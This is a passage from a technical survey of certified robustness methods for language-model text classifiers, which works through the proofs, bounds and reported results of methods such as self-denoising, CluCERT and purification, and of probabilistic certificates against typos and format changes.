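The argument fails when the cleaning step uses information beyond the masked copy it is cleaning. If it looks up the hidden word, for example to replace it with a synonym, then hiding a changed word no longer makes the copies identical. If it edits the prompt before masking, one changed word may become several. If it compares the copies with each other, a change in a few of them can affect how it cleans the rest. Each of these steps needs its own proof. AdaptDel similarly needed its own proof because it let the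 deletion rate depend on the prompt.

### Letting the model fill in its own gaps

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same language model to clean the altered copies and to classify them. The model first receives a masked copy and an instruction to complete the sentence fluently without changing its meaning. It then classifies the completed sentence in a second run.

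When few words are left, the model may invent a sentence with a different meaning. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same work, therefore switches methods at a masking rate of 60%. Below that rate the model fills in the gaps, and above it a program deletes the mask symbols. Both methods use only the masked copy, so the certificate still holds.

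The experiments used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, without further training. When up to 5% of the words could change, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher with self-denoising than with masking alone on SST-2 film reviews, and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative increases, because both papers describe a rise from 58.5% to 70.0% in another test as a 19.7% increase.

The model's guesses at the masked words probably had little to do with the AG News result. A typical item has about 43 words, so changing 5% of them means changing two. At a masking rate of 60%, two changed words affect 64% of the copies, which is too many to certify even a unanimous vote. Certifying two words requires a higher rate, at which the method deletes the masks instead of filling them in. The gain may simply come from removing long runs of a symbol that was rare in Alpaca's training data.

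The absolute levels of certified accuracy may be too high. For certification, Zhang and colleagues refer readers to RanMASK's procedure, which replaces the worst-case factor β with an estimate. The comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy than the levels, since both use the same rule.

Self-denoising also recovered the accuracy lost to masking. On unaltered SST-2 text, Alpaca scored 89.0% without smoothing, 84.0% with masking and 90.0% with self-denoising. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, it scored 52.5% with masking alone and 64.5% with self-denoising. Under the same attack on AG News, it scored 58.0% with masking alone and 70.0% with self-denoising. All the reported accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests test sets of about 200 texts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

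Filling in the masks doubles the number of model runs, because each copy needs one run for the repair and another for the answer. With RanMASK's 6,000 copies, that would be 12,000 runs per prompt. Ji and colleagues list running time as the method's main limitation. Deleting the masks needs no extra runs and makes the copies shorter.

*MaskPure* uses two separate BERT models, one trained to fill in masked text from the dataset and the other an ordinary classifier. On AG News, it reports the same median certified radius as RanMASK at every masking rate from 40% to 70% that both tested. Refilling therefore let a classifier that had never trained on masked text match RanMASK's certificates, but it didn't enlarge them. MaskPure's strongest results against real attacks come from 11 copies at a masking rate of 30%, which is too low for the masking bound to certify even one changed word. With TextFooler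 choosing from up to 50 synonyms per word, accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 16.5% for the undefended classifier.

### CluCERT's four steps

*CluCERT*, which appeared in December 2025 and then at the AAAI 2026 conference, tries to fix two weaknesses of self-denoising: nobody checks the words that the model fills in, and the extra runs are expensive. It works as follows:

1. A language model rates how important each word of the prompt is, on a four-level scale. It does this several times with differently worded instructions, and a program keeps a fixed number of the highest-rated words.
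2. A program makes random copies of the shortened text by replacing some words with synonyms. These come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
3. BERT turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. The program keeps only the largest group. It also discards copies that are too dissimilar to the original.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program computes a certified radius from the vote.

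One example is a 15-word sentence praising an airline's response to delayed flights. Shortening it leaves "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers". In the copies, "flights" may become "travel", "genuine" may become "real", and "concern" may become "care".

The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, with 2,000 examples from each dataset, 1,000 copies per example and a confidence level of 95%. The datasets included SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. The other two methods also received shortened texts.

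| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for 30% to 46% of CluCERT's gain over self-denoising, and the synonym step accounts for the rest. The radii vary a lot between texts, and on SST-2 their standard deviation is as large as their average.

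A separate test on the open model Vicuna measured the effect of shortening. On SST-2, shortening reduced the success rate of the TextBugger attack from 45.5% to 41.3% and left accuracy on clean text at 91.0%. On AG News, the success rate fell from 32.7% to 29.8%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 85.0% to 84.3%.

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising when both processed 1,000 copies of one text. Most of the speedup comes from looking up synonyms instead of using a language model to generate them. The model still has to classify every copy that remains after clustering.

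### Problems in CluCERT's proof

CluCERT certifies a prediction if the correct label leads every other label by more than 2γΔ, where Δ is the share of copies that keep at least one changed word and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary masking bound for several labels. A smaller γ gives larger radii, so the proof depends on how γ is derived.

Appendix A of *CluCERT* defines γ as the highest probability, over all allowed changes and all copies that keep a changed word, that the change alters the predicted label. By this definition, γ is 1 if even one allowed change reliably flips the label of one copy, which is true of almost any useful classifier. But the appendix then sets γ to about p, the correct label's vote share, by assuming that the model's vote on a copy is roughly independent of whether the copy keeps a changed word. It describes the result as a practical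 certificate under that assumption. So γ is an estimate, the same one that RanMASK uses for β.

An attacker can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem depends on one number, and each masked copy shows 20% of the words. The model answers correctly whenever it sees the number, and otherwise spreads its guesses so that no wrong answer gets more than 5% of the votes. The correct answer then gets 20%. With γ = 0.2, the required lead is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. The actual lead is 0.15, so the rule certifies the answer against any one-word change, even though changing the number removes every vote for the correct answer.

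*RobustMask* defends the same approximation with an experiment on 100 examples from a search dataset, in which β was close to the smoothed model's score. However, the experiment averaged over randomly chosen positions, so it can't rule out that a few words matter much more than the rest.

With more than two labels, γ ≈ p would be too small even if the independence assumption held. CluCERT also uses γΔ as the limit on the votes a rival can gain, but a rival can gain every affected copy that didn't already vote for it. In the earlier example, the vote shares are 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%, and each copy keeps five of 50 words. CluCERT's rule certifies four changed words. Correcting the limit on the rival's gain reduces this to three, and also dropping the independence assumption reduces it to two.

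The synonym step causes a more basic problem because it breaks an assumption in Appendix A, that two prompts produce the same copy whenever the program replaces all the words in which they differ. This is true if the replacements depend only on the remaining words, but in the airline example they are synonyms of the replaced words. If an attacker changes "genuine" to "fake", the program replaces "fake" with a synonym of "fake", so the copies still differ. Every copy may then be affected, so the masking bound gives no guarantee.

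SAFER (Ye and colleagues) avoids this problem by basing the bound on overlaps between replacement lists and allowing only listed synonyms. CluCERT doesn't calculate any overlaps, and it claims protection against every replacement word. Its average radius on GSM8K is above one, which implies that, for many problems, the answer stays the same when any one word changes, including a number. This can't be right, because a model that can do arithmetic should change its answer when a number in the problem changes.

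Clustering also needs a proof, but Theorem 2 mostly assumes its conclusion. It assumes that clustering raises the correct label's vote share by at least ε and lowers every other label's share by at least ε, and concludes that the certified radius must grow. Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the radius is a whole number and a small ε may leave it unchanged.

A higher vote share also doesn't justify the same bound, because it is now computed over fewer copies. Suppose there are two labels, and 700 of 1,000 copies vote correctly. The largest cluster has 500 copies, of which 450 vote correctly, so clustering raises the share from 70% to 90%. Ignoring sampling error and taking γ = 1, the rule now allows any Δ below 0.4, up from 0.2. But with Δ = 0.2, a change can affect 200 of the 1,000 copies. If all 200 are among the cluster's 450 correct ones, only 250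 of its 500 votes are still correct, which is a tie. Clustering gains nothing here because it discards 250 correct votes and 250 wrong ones. It helps only when it discards more wrong votes than correct ones.

This calculation can overstate robustness because it assumes that the same cluster stays the largest. A changed prompt produces different copies, so another cluster may become the largest. The similarity filter has the same weakness, because after an attack it compares the copies with the attacker's text instead of the original.

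Finally, CluCERT computes its radius on the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full prompt. Suppose shortening the airline sentence to four words gives "response delayed flights thoughtful". The attacker then replaces "the" before "delayed" with "terrible", and the language model rates "terrible" among the four most important words. The shortened text becomes "response terrible delayed flights", which differs from the old one in three of four positions. A certificate for two changed words doesn't cover this, even though the attacker changed only one word of the prompt.

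*CluCERT*'s guarantee applies to the shortened text, so it protects a user only if small changes to the prompt cause small changes to that text, which *CluCERT* doesn't prove. *CluCERT* presents the shorter text as an advantage because the guarantee then concerns the core meaning. Masking the full prompt first and then shortening each masked copy separately would fix the problem. Shortening would then be part of the base model, so the certificate would apply to the full prompt, but each copy would require at least one more model run.

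The radii in the table are therefore not certificates for the original prompts. This includes the radii for RanMASK and self-denoising, because the experiments shortened their texts too.

### Purification and the knapsack bound

Purification first adds random noise to a prompt, which breaks up an attacker's chosen wording, and then has a model restore readable text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for votes that use either of two kinds of noise. One hides each token with a fixed probability, and the other replaces it with a random token from the vocabulary. Text diffusion models learn to reverse such noise, so they are well suited to purification. The bound holds for any base model whose output lies between 0 and 1, and a purifier that works on each noisy copy separately counts as part of the base model, so the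 bound still holds when one is added.

The bound gives the lowest vote share the correct label could have after an allowed change to the prompt, given its share p on the original prompt.

As in AdaptDel, finding this worst case is a knapsack problem. A copy's weight is its probability under the original prompt, and its value is its probability under the changed one. A program takes copies in order of value divided by weight, starting with the lowest, until their total weight is p, taking only a fraction of the last one if needed. There are too many copies to list, so the program groups those with the same ratio.

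With masking there are only two groups. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability 0.9, and the attacker changes two tokens. Both are hidden in 0.9² = 81% of the copies, and these are equally likely under either prompt, so their ratio is 1. The other 19% can't arise from the changed prompt, so their ratio is 0. If p = 0.80, the worst case puts 0.19 of the correct votes on copies that disappear and 0.61 on copies that remain. The vote share after the change is therefore at least 0.61. In general, if the noise hides each token with probability h and d tokens change, the share is at least

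p − (1 − hᵈ).

This is the same limit that random deletion gives for substitutions. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more from p alone, because the knapsack solution describes a possible base model that reaches the bound exactly. In the example, estimating β or γ by p gives a lower limit of 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.648. That can't be a valid guarantee, because the base model in the knapsack solution ends up at 0.61.

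A method can do better only by using more information about the model. One valid way would be to count, for every pair of positions, the correct votes among copies that hide both, and to use the lowest count. A 50-word prompt has 1,225 pairs, but they can all use the same set of copies, so no pair needs its own model runs. The error level would have to be split among the pairs, which requires a somewhat larger sample.

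When the base model gives only yes-or-no answers, each copy must go into the knapsack whole or be left out. This can tighten the bound, but the calculation may take exponential time. Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in all their experiments. They also prove that the bound never falls as p rises, so it is safe to replace the unknown p with its Clopper–Pearson lower bound.

For the same vote share p, random replacement gives certificates at least as large as masking does, because a random token may be the one the attacker chose, so a few more copies can arise from both the original and the attacked prompt. If the noise replaces each token with probability 0.9, choosing uniformly among the other tokens in a vocabulary of size V, the bound for one changed token improves by 0.9/(V − 1) when p is between 0.1 and 1 − 0.9/(V − 1). That is 3.5 percentage points with 27 characters but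 only about 0.002 points with 50,000 tokens. Above that range the gain grows, reaching 10 points at p = 1, but with 50,000 tokens the range extends to about 99.998%. With a vocabulary that large, the choice between masking and random replacement therefore depends mostly on which one the purifier and classifier handle better, since that determines p.

Chen and colleagues used random replacement to certify safety detectors, which are models that flag harmful requests. On AdvBench, a collection of such requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41 tokens, but in that case the attacker could change only a padded region at the end of the prompt. The averages aren't comparable because both the detector and the allowed changes differ.

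These certificates guarantee only that harmful requests stay flagged. A detector that flags every prompt would get the largest radius the noise allows, and lowering the score needed to flag a prompt also makes certificates easier to obtain. The radii are therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the same detector flags harmless prompts.

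## Certificates for random typos and format changes

Zhou and colleagues certify a model that answers each prompt once, whereas the voting methods certify a majority vote over many copies of a prompt. Their probabilistic certificate allows the model to be wrong on a share φ of random perturbations. Format perturbations change the template around the text, and text perturbations add keyboard typos, invisible characters and markup. On the task with the parrot story, format changes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by 20.9 points, and text changes lowered it by 16.7 points.

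### A shift that doesn't average out

Zhou and colleagues argue that the increases and decreases that random typos cause in a model's scores often don't cancel out. They define the perturbation-induced bias as the average amount by which perturbations move an internal feature or a logit away from its clean value.

Even symmetric noise can cause a bias. Suppose a ReLU's input is 0 on the clean prompt, and perturbations add or subtract 1 with equal probability. The ReLU then outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average output is 0.5, while its clean output is 0. Drawing more perturbed copies gives a more precise estimate of this shift but doesn't make it smaller.

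More generally, let M be any part of the network that turns a vector h into a number, and let δ be the random change that a perturbation makes to h. The shift is f = M(h + δ) − M(h), and the bias is the average of f over perturbations. The bias can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhou and colleagues used format changes on one task to measure it for all 4,096 features that Llama 3.1 8B computes just before its logits, and a large proportion had a nonzero bias.

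They then derive two limits ε on how far the output of M moves. Each holds for all of m prompts at once with probability at least 1 − φ:

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))  (1)

ε = C + √(mV/φ)  (2)

C is the largest absolute bias among the m prompts. Equation (1) assumes that the n coordinates of h move independently, each by at most c, and that M has Lipschitz constant γ, so its output changes by at most γ times the length of δ. Equation (2) requires only V, the largest variance of the shift on any prompt. Zhou and colleagues call ε a robustness radius, but unlike a certified radius, it is better when smaller.

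Both equations split the shift into its average, which contributes C, and its deviation from that average. McDiarmid's inequality limits the deviation in (1), because no single coordinate can change the output much, and Chebyshev's inequality limits it in (2). The factor m appears because the failure probabilities of the prompts add up, which makes (2) very loose for large sets of prompts. With m = 70 and φ = 0.05, the values Zhou and colleagues use in their measurements, the second term is 37 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a single prompt.

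A small variance can't make up for a large bias. If every new format lowers the margin by exactly 0.5, the variance is zero, but a prompt with a clean margin of 0.3 fails every time.

The argument about Lipschitz constants is weaker. C can't be large when γ is close to zero, although equation (1) seems to allow it. The length of δ is at most c√n, so neither the output of M nor its average can move by more than cγ√n. This limit holds with certainty and is always smaller than the second term of (1) alone, so (1) never improves on it.

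Still, lowering γ may not help in practice. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both γ and every margin by ten, so the predictions are no more robust. Training a model to have a small γ relative to its margins can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did with LipsLev.

### Evidence from other models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also found systematic shifts of this kind when it tested four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters on Korean exam questions. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so a mistyped letter can turn a block into a different valid syllable or break it apart. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

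Lee and Lee also compared the models' internal vectors for clean and mistyped questions. Typos shifted the vectors in a common direction, whether or not the model still answered correctly. To check that the shift wasn't specific to one kind of typo, they trained a linear detector on three kinds and tested it on different questions with a fourth kind. Given one clean and one mistyped question, the detector scored the mistyped one higher 90% to 94% of the time, averaged over the kinds of typo.

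This is good evidence that typos cause a systematic shift, but it doesn't show that the shift lowers the margin. A change in the features affects the margin between two labels only to the extent that it points along the difference between their weights. Since the shift also appears in questions that the model gets right, much of it may be harmless.

Format changes can also cause a shared shift. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors that represent 1,036 concepts inside language models across several prompt formats. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement between two formats, but would have accounted for only 0.2% to 0.3% if the concepts had moved in random directions. These vectors represent concepts rather than individual prompts, so the result supports the idea of a shared shift but doesn't measure the bias in a certificate.

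Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how similar GPT-2's internal vectors remain when its input changes. Among six kinds of perturbation, typos and random characters reduced similarity the most. The similarity measure subtracts the average from each set of vectors before comparing them, so it ignores any shift that is the same for every vector. The lower similarity therefore suggests that typos do more than cause such a shift. Part of the drop may come from typos changing how the text splits into tokens, so that the comparison pairs vectors from different words.

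Zhou and colleagues were surprised by how much damage random perturbations did, because earlier theory suggested that random effects should largely cancel when a model's features vary in many directions. They found that each task's features varied in only about four or five main directions, so random effects can cancel less. They therefore expect bias to matter less for tasks whose features vary in more directions.

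### From the shift to a certificate

To certify a prediction, we need to know how perturbations change its margin. Let ρ be the clean margin, measured as a distance as described earlier, and let Z be the change in the margin under a random perturbation. The answer stays correct as long as ρ + Z is positive.

Let μ be the average of Z. If perturbations usually hurt, μ is negative. An answer can be wrong only if Z falls below its average by ρ + μ or more. So if we can find a distance ξ such that Z falls that far below its average with probability at most φ, the prompt is certified when

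ρ ≥ −μ + ξ.

The first term is the average loss of margin, and the second allows for the spread around that average. If the average loss grows by 0.1, the required margin also grows by 0.1.

Three standard inequalities give a value for ξ. Suppose Z has standard deviation σ and always lies between l and u, an interval of width w = u − l, and let κ = ln(1/φ).

- Hoeffding's inequality gives ξ = w√(κ/2). It uses the width of the interval but not the standard deviation.
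- Bernstein's inequality gives ξ = g + √(g² + 2κσ²), where g = wκ/3. It uses both, and can be much tighter for an average of many numbers that have a small variance.
- Chebyshev's inequality gives ξ = σ/√φ. It needs no interval. If more than a share φ of the copies were at least a distance ξ from the average, they alone would make the variance larger than σ².

Zhou and colleagues use the smaller of the Hoeffding and Bernstein terms in Theorem F.1. They also mention Chebyshev's inequality and its one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, as less conservative alternatives. For Cantelli's inequality, ξ is σ√((1 − φ)/φ), or 3σ when φ = 0.1.

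Suppose φ = 0.1 and perturbations change the margin by between −0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the clean margin each method requires. The range row assumes only that no perturbation lowers the margin by more than 0.6.

| Method | Average loss + spread | Margin required |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 0.2 + 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Hoeffding | 0.2 + 0.86 | 1.06 |
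| Range | not used | just over 0.60 |
| Chebyshev | 0.2 + 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Cantelli | 0.2 + 0.30 | 0.50 |

A prompt with a margin of 0.8 fails the Hoeffding test, even though no perturbation in the interval can change its answer.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help here

At φ = 0.1, Hoeffding's condition is always stricter than the range condition, not just in this example. Its spread term is 1.073w, which is more than the width of the interval. The average μ can't exceed u, so Hoeffding's condition requires a margin of at least −u + 1.073w, which equals −l + 0.073w. The range condition requires only a margin above −l. Hoeffding's condition is also stricter at any other φ below about 13.5%.

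Bernstein's inequality doesn't help either. At φ = 0.1, its spread term would be 1.535w even if the standard deviation were zero, which is larger than Hoeffding's. Theorem F.1 takes the smaller of the two terms, which is then always Hoeffding's, so any prompt the theorem certifies has a margin large enough to survive every shift in the interval.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their inequalities are conservative but don't compare them with the range, although the comparison follows from their formulas. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are most useful for sums and averages of many independent quantities, where deviations partly cancel. Here they apply to one shift at a time, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

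Chebyshev's inequality can give a better test than the range because it accounts for how rare large shifts are. In the example, it does so if the standard deviation is below 0.126. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would require a margin of 0.83, and the range would again be the better test.

### What the proof assumes

The calculation above uses the average under the actual distribution of perturbations, D. Theorem F.1 instead compares D with a uniform distribution over a box of possible changes, which makes three assumptions necessary:

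1. A perturbation falls outside the box with probability at most ε, where ε is smaller than φ.
2. Inside the box, no set of outcomes is more than K times as likely under D as under the uniform distribution.
3. Every change in the box moves the margin by no more than a known amount.

The proof then replaces κ with ln(K/(φ − ε)). If K = 2 and ε = 0.02, the margin required by Hoeffding's bound in the example rises from 1.06 to 1.21.

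K can be enormous if the box has many dimensions. Suppose D spreads each of 4,096 features evenly over only half of its permitted interval. Then K is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, and Hoeffding's spread term grows from about 2 times the largest shift in the box to about 75 times that shift. Remark F.3 in Zhou and colleagues avoids this by projecting the change in the features, for each rival label, onto the direction that separates that label from the correct one. The box then becomes an interval, and the uniform distribution on it has a known average and variance.

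The second assumption can't hold exactly for text. A finite set of formats or typos produces a finite set of feature vectors, each with positive probability. A continuous uniform distribution gives any single point probability zero, so no finite K is large enough. One could apply the assumption only to the region where the answer is wrong, but this requires knowing much of what the certificate is meant to prove. A cleaner solution is to drop the uniform distribution and use the actual average of the shifts, as in the worked example.

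In one dimension, the uniform distribution also makes the inequalities unnecessary, because its tail is easy to calculate. If the shifts were uniform between −0.6 and 0.2, exactly 10% of them would be at or below −0.52, so a margin of 0.52 would be enough, compared with 1.06 under Hoeffding's inequality.

Remark F.3 also misstates the average of the uniform distribution as half the interval's width, when it is the midpoint, (l + u)/2. The two are equal only if the interval starts at zero. For the interval from −0.6 to 0.2, the printed formula gives 0.4 instead of −0.2. This error would reduce Hoeffding's required margin to 0.46. With uniform shifts, a prompt with that margin would fail on about 18% of perturbed copies, above the permitted 10%.

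The error may be only in the printed text. With the wrong average, Hoeffding's test would be more lenient than Chebyshev's in the worked example, but in the results Zhou and colleagues report, Hoeffding's test doesn't certify more prompts than Chebyshev's on any task.

With several rival labels, each has its own test and failure allowance, and the allowances add up. Splitting φ = 0.1 equally among three rivals gives each 0.033. If each rival had the shifts in the example, the margin required by Chebyshev's inequality would rise from 0.52 to 0.75. Using the full 0.1 for each rival would guarantee correct answers on only 70% of perturbed copies.

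Finally, like any probabilistic certificate, this one covers random changes but not deliberately chosen ones. Chan and colleagues compared the two by replacing tokens at the same positions in a text, either with random tokens or with tokens chosen to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models they tested.

### Estimating the interval from a sample

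Nobody knows l and u in advance, so Zhou and colleagues estimate them from half of a prompt's perturbed copies and use the other half to check the certificate. For format changes, they reserve 70 of 200 formats (35%) for testing, and half of those 70, or 35, are available for estimating the interval.

The lowest shift among 35 copies is probably not the lowest possible. On average, a new copy has at most a 1 in 36 chance of falling below it. This is well within φ = 0.1, but for a particular sample of 35 the chance may exceed φ. Theorem F.1 treats the interval as known and has no term for this error. A complete guarantee would need a confidence level, like the one in the Clopper–Pearson method.

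The check on the other half is somewhat reassuring. On prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality, the unmodified models' balanced accuracy on perturbed copies was between 98.4% and 100% on every task with at least one certified prompt, above the certified level of 90%. These figures combine many prompts, however, so accuracy could still be below 90% on a few of them.

### What the certificate adds to counting

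The simplest alternative is to count correct answers on random copies. If the answers on 29 copies are all correct, that is enough for φ = 0.1 at 95% confidence. This method requires no interval and no assumption about the size of the shifts.

If l is the lowest shift in the sample, a clean margin above −l means that the model answered every sampled copy correctly. At φ = 0.1, a prompt can pass Hoeffding's test only if its margin is above −l, so every prompt that passes with 35 sampled copies has 35 correct answers. Counting would also certify every such prompt from the same copies, with a lower bound of 91.8%, and it can certify prompts that Hoeffding's test rejects.

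Chebyshev's inequality is different because it can certify a prompt even when some of the sampled answers are wrong. If the test uses the sample's own average and standard deviation, a prompt can pass with up to three wrong answers out of 35. But a prompt with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would produce three or fewer wrong answers more than half the time, so such a sample proves very little. Chebyshev's inequality is valid for the true average and standard deviation, and it only appears to improve on counting because the test treats estimates as exact.

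Correcting for this can remove the advantage. In the worked example, with 35 copies and the interval taken as known, the true average loss could exceed the sample average by 0.17 at 95% confidence. Allowing for that error alone raises the margin required by Chebyshev's inequality from 0.52 to 0.68, above the 0.6 required by the range. The estimated standard deviation also needs an allowance for error.

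Chebyshev's test could instead use the standard deviation of a uniform distribution on the interval. The required margin in the example would then be 0.93, so this version would also be stricter than the range. Zhou and colleagues don't give their formula for Chebyshev's test, so it is hard to tell which of these problems affects their certificates.

Margins could still be useful for very small failure allowances. Counting treats a barely correct copy the same as one that is correct by a wide margin, so it needs a large sample to show that failures are rare. If there were good reason to believe that the shifts in the example follow a bell curve, a prompt with a margin of 0.6 would be four standard deviations from failure, and about one copy in 32,000 would be wrong. Showing this by counting would take about 95,000 copies, all answered correctly. But the bell-curve estimate depends on the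 shape of the curve far from its centre, about which a small sample gives almost no information.

Margins can also help explain a failure. If a prompt has a clean margin of 0.3 and random changes reduce it by 0.5 on average with hardly any spread, the problem is bias, and subtracting a correction from the scores might solve it. If the average loss is zero but the shifts vary widely, a constant correction won't help. Counting wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these cases. Being able to distinguish them is probably the most useful part of the approach, and it motivates debiasing.

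### The case for lower inference cost

Zhou and colleagues say their approach takes much less computation than voting. Their model answers each prompt in a single run, even with a correction for bias.

That comparison is fair for answering prompts but not for certifying them. According to the paper's appendix, a guarantee for an individual prompt requires either sampling perturbations of that prompt or already knowing how perturbations affect it. With sampling, the certificate takes about as many runs as counting, a few dozen at φ = 0.1. Both take far fewer runs than certifying a vote, but their guarantees are weaker.

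Counting also requires less access to the model than the margin certificate, which needs the feature vectors and the weights that turn them into logits. When the correct answer to a question is unknown, either method can certify only that the prediction is stable.

The approach would take much less computation if perturbations shifted every prompt in nearly the same way. The average loss of margin and its spread could then be measured once, on a calibration set, and a new prompt could be certified from its clean margin with a single run. Lee and Lee's detector worked on questions it had never seen, so typos do seem to have some effects in common across prompts. But the bias in Zhou and colleagues' definition depends on the prompt, and a threshold based on the average prompt could certify one whose margin falls much further. Allowing for such prompts would make a shared threshold stricter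 for all the others.

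## Counting certified and failing prompts across datasets

Papers usually report shares and averages over a test set and rarely list the certificate for each prompt. The same results can give quite different numbers depending on which prompts are counted.

### One hundred invented prompts

Suppose we give 100 prompts to a classifier that may abstain. For each prediction, a worst-case method then looks for the largest number of word edits under which it can prove that the prediction stays the same.

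| Clean prompt | Prompts | No certificate | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 84 | 24 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstained | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clean accuracy is 84%. Someone who leaves out the abstentions gets 84/94, or 89.4%, for the same classifier.

At radius 1, the method certifies 60 right answers and four wrong ones. The certified fraction is therefore 64% if a certificate only has to prove that the answer stays the same, and 60% if the answer must also be right. The second figure is the certified accuracy, which falls to 40% at a radius of two edits, 15% at three and 5% at four. The median radius, as RanMASK defines it, is 1, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

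The radii of the right answers add up to 120. Dividing by all 100 prompts gives an average radius of 1.20, dividing by the 84 right answers gives 1.43, and dividing by the 60 certified ones gives 2.00. The first average also equals the sum of the certified accuracies (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05), because a prompt with radius 3 counts once at each of the first three radii. An average doesn't show how the radii are distributed across prompts. Twelve prompts with a radius of 10 and 88 with no certificate would also average 1.20.

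To sort the prompts without a certificate, we run an attack that searches for edits that make the model's answer wrong. Suppose it succeeds on nine of the 84 correctly answered prompts with one edit and on 20 with two.

| | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and right | 60 | 40 |
| Refuted (wrong already, or broken by the attack) | 19 | 30 |
| Undecided | 15 | 24 |
| Abstained | 6 | 6 |

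The failing fraction at one edit is 40%. The six abstentions fit best with the undecided prompts, because the classifier gave no answer that an edit could change. A paper that counts them as errors would report 25 refuted prompts instead of 19.

### Between the certificate and the attack

True robust accuracy is the share of prompts that the classifier gets right under every allowed edit. It is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the best known attack. In the invented dataset, if an abstention counts as a failure, true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75% for one edit and between 40% and 64% for two. The attack has to stay inside the same perturbation set as the certificate. If it breaks a certified prompt, either it has left that set or the certificate is false.

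Certificates based on votes can make the lower limit slightly too high. If 40 prompts should not be certified, a test at 95% confidence would still certify up to two of them on average.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the true figure for one-character edits by testing every edit. For each dataset, the table shows the classifier that did best under LipsLev, their method based on Lipschitz constants. The attack is Charmer, and all figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

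| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under attack | True robust accuracy | Certified by intervals | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.26 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 |
| Fake and genuine news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 |

The attack's estimate was never more than 0.13 points above the true figure, so nearly all the undecided texts were robust. On IMDB, the two methods certified 61.50% and 31.37% of the texts for the same classifier and the same edits. Certified accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method of proof, and a low figure alone is weak evidence of a fragile model. An attack may be less reliable with two edits, where there are far more possible versions and nobody has checked them all.

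The gap can be even wider for probabilistic certificates. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with random typos, invisible characters and markup. The version of their margin test based on Chebyshev's inequality certified one of 70 prompts. On the other 69, the model's balanced accuracy over perturbed copies was 97.5%. If its plain accuracy was similar, the average failure rate was about 2.5%, and at most a quarter of these prompts could have a failure rate above the permitted 10%. At least three quarters would then be within the limit, although none of them was certified. Each question has several wrong options, and each option has its own test, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

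### When the sample is too small to certify anything

A certified fraction may be zero because of the test itself. Even if none of a prompt's N copies fail, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at error level δ is only δ^(1/N), so no prompt can be certified if the certificate requires a higher value.

*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) uses models that read invented clinical notes, decide whether a diagnosis came before, during or after the start of treatment, and point to the words that support the answer. To certify a note, Andrew made 100 altered versions, each with one or two edits such as a changed abbreviation, a scanning error, an inserted token or a synonym. Both the answer and the supporting evidence had to remain stable, and each had its own lower bound.

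One model was built on BERT. Its test required both bounds to reach 99%, with a total error level of 1%, or 0.5% for each bound. Even if all 100 versions pass, the bound is only 0.005^(1/100), or 94.8%. The number needed is

N ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 527.2,

so 528 versions. The run certified none of its 30 notes, and it would have certified none for a model that ignored the edits completely. Andrew accordingly says that the rate of zero is not an estimate of robustness.

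The other model was Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. Both bounds had to reach 95%, with a total error level of 5%, so 72 versions would have been enough. The run certified five of 20 notes. One failure in 100 versions lowers the bound to 94.55%, so a note qualified only if neither its answer nor its evidence changed in any version. With only 20 notes, this 25% rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 49%.

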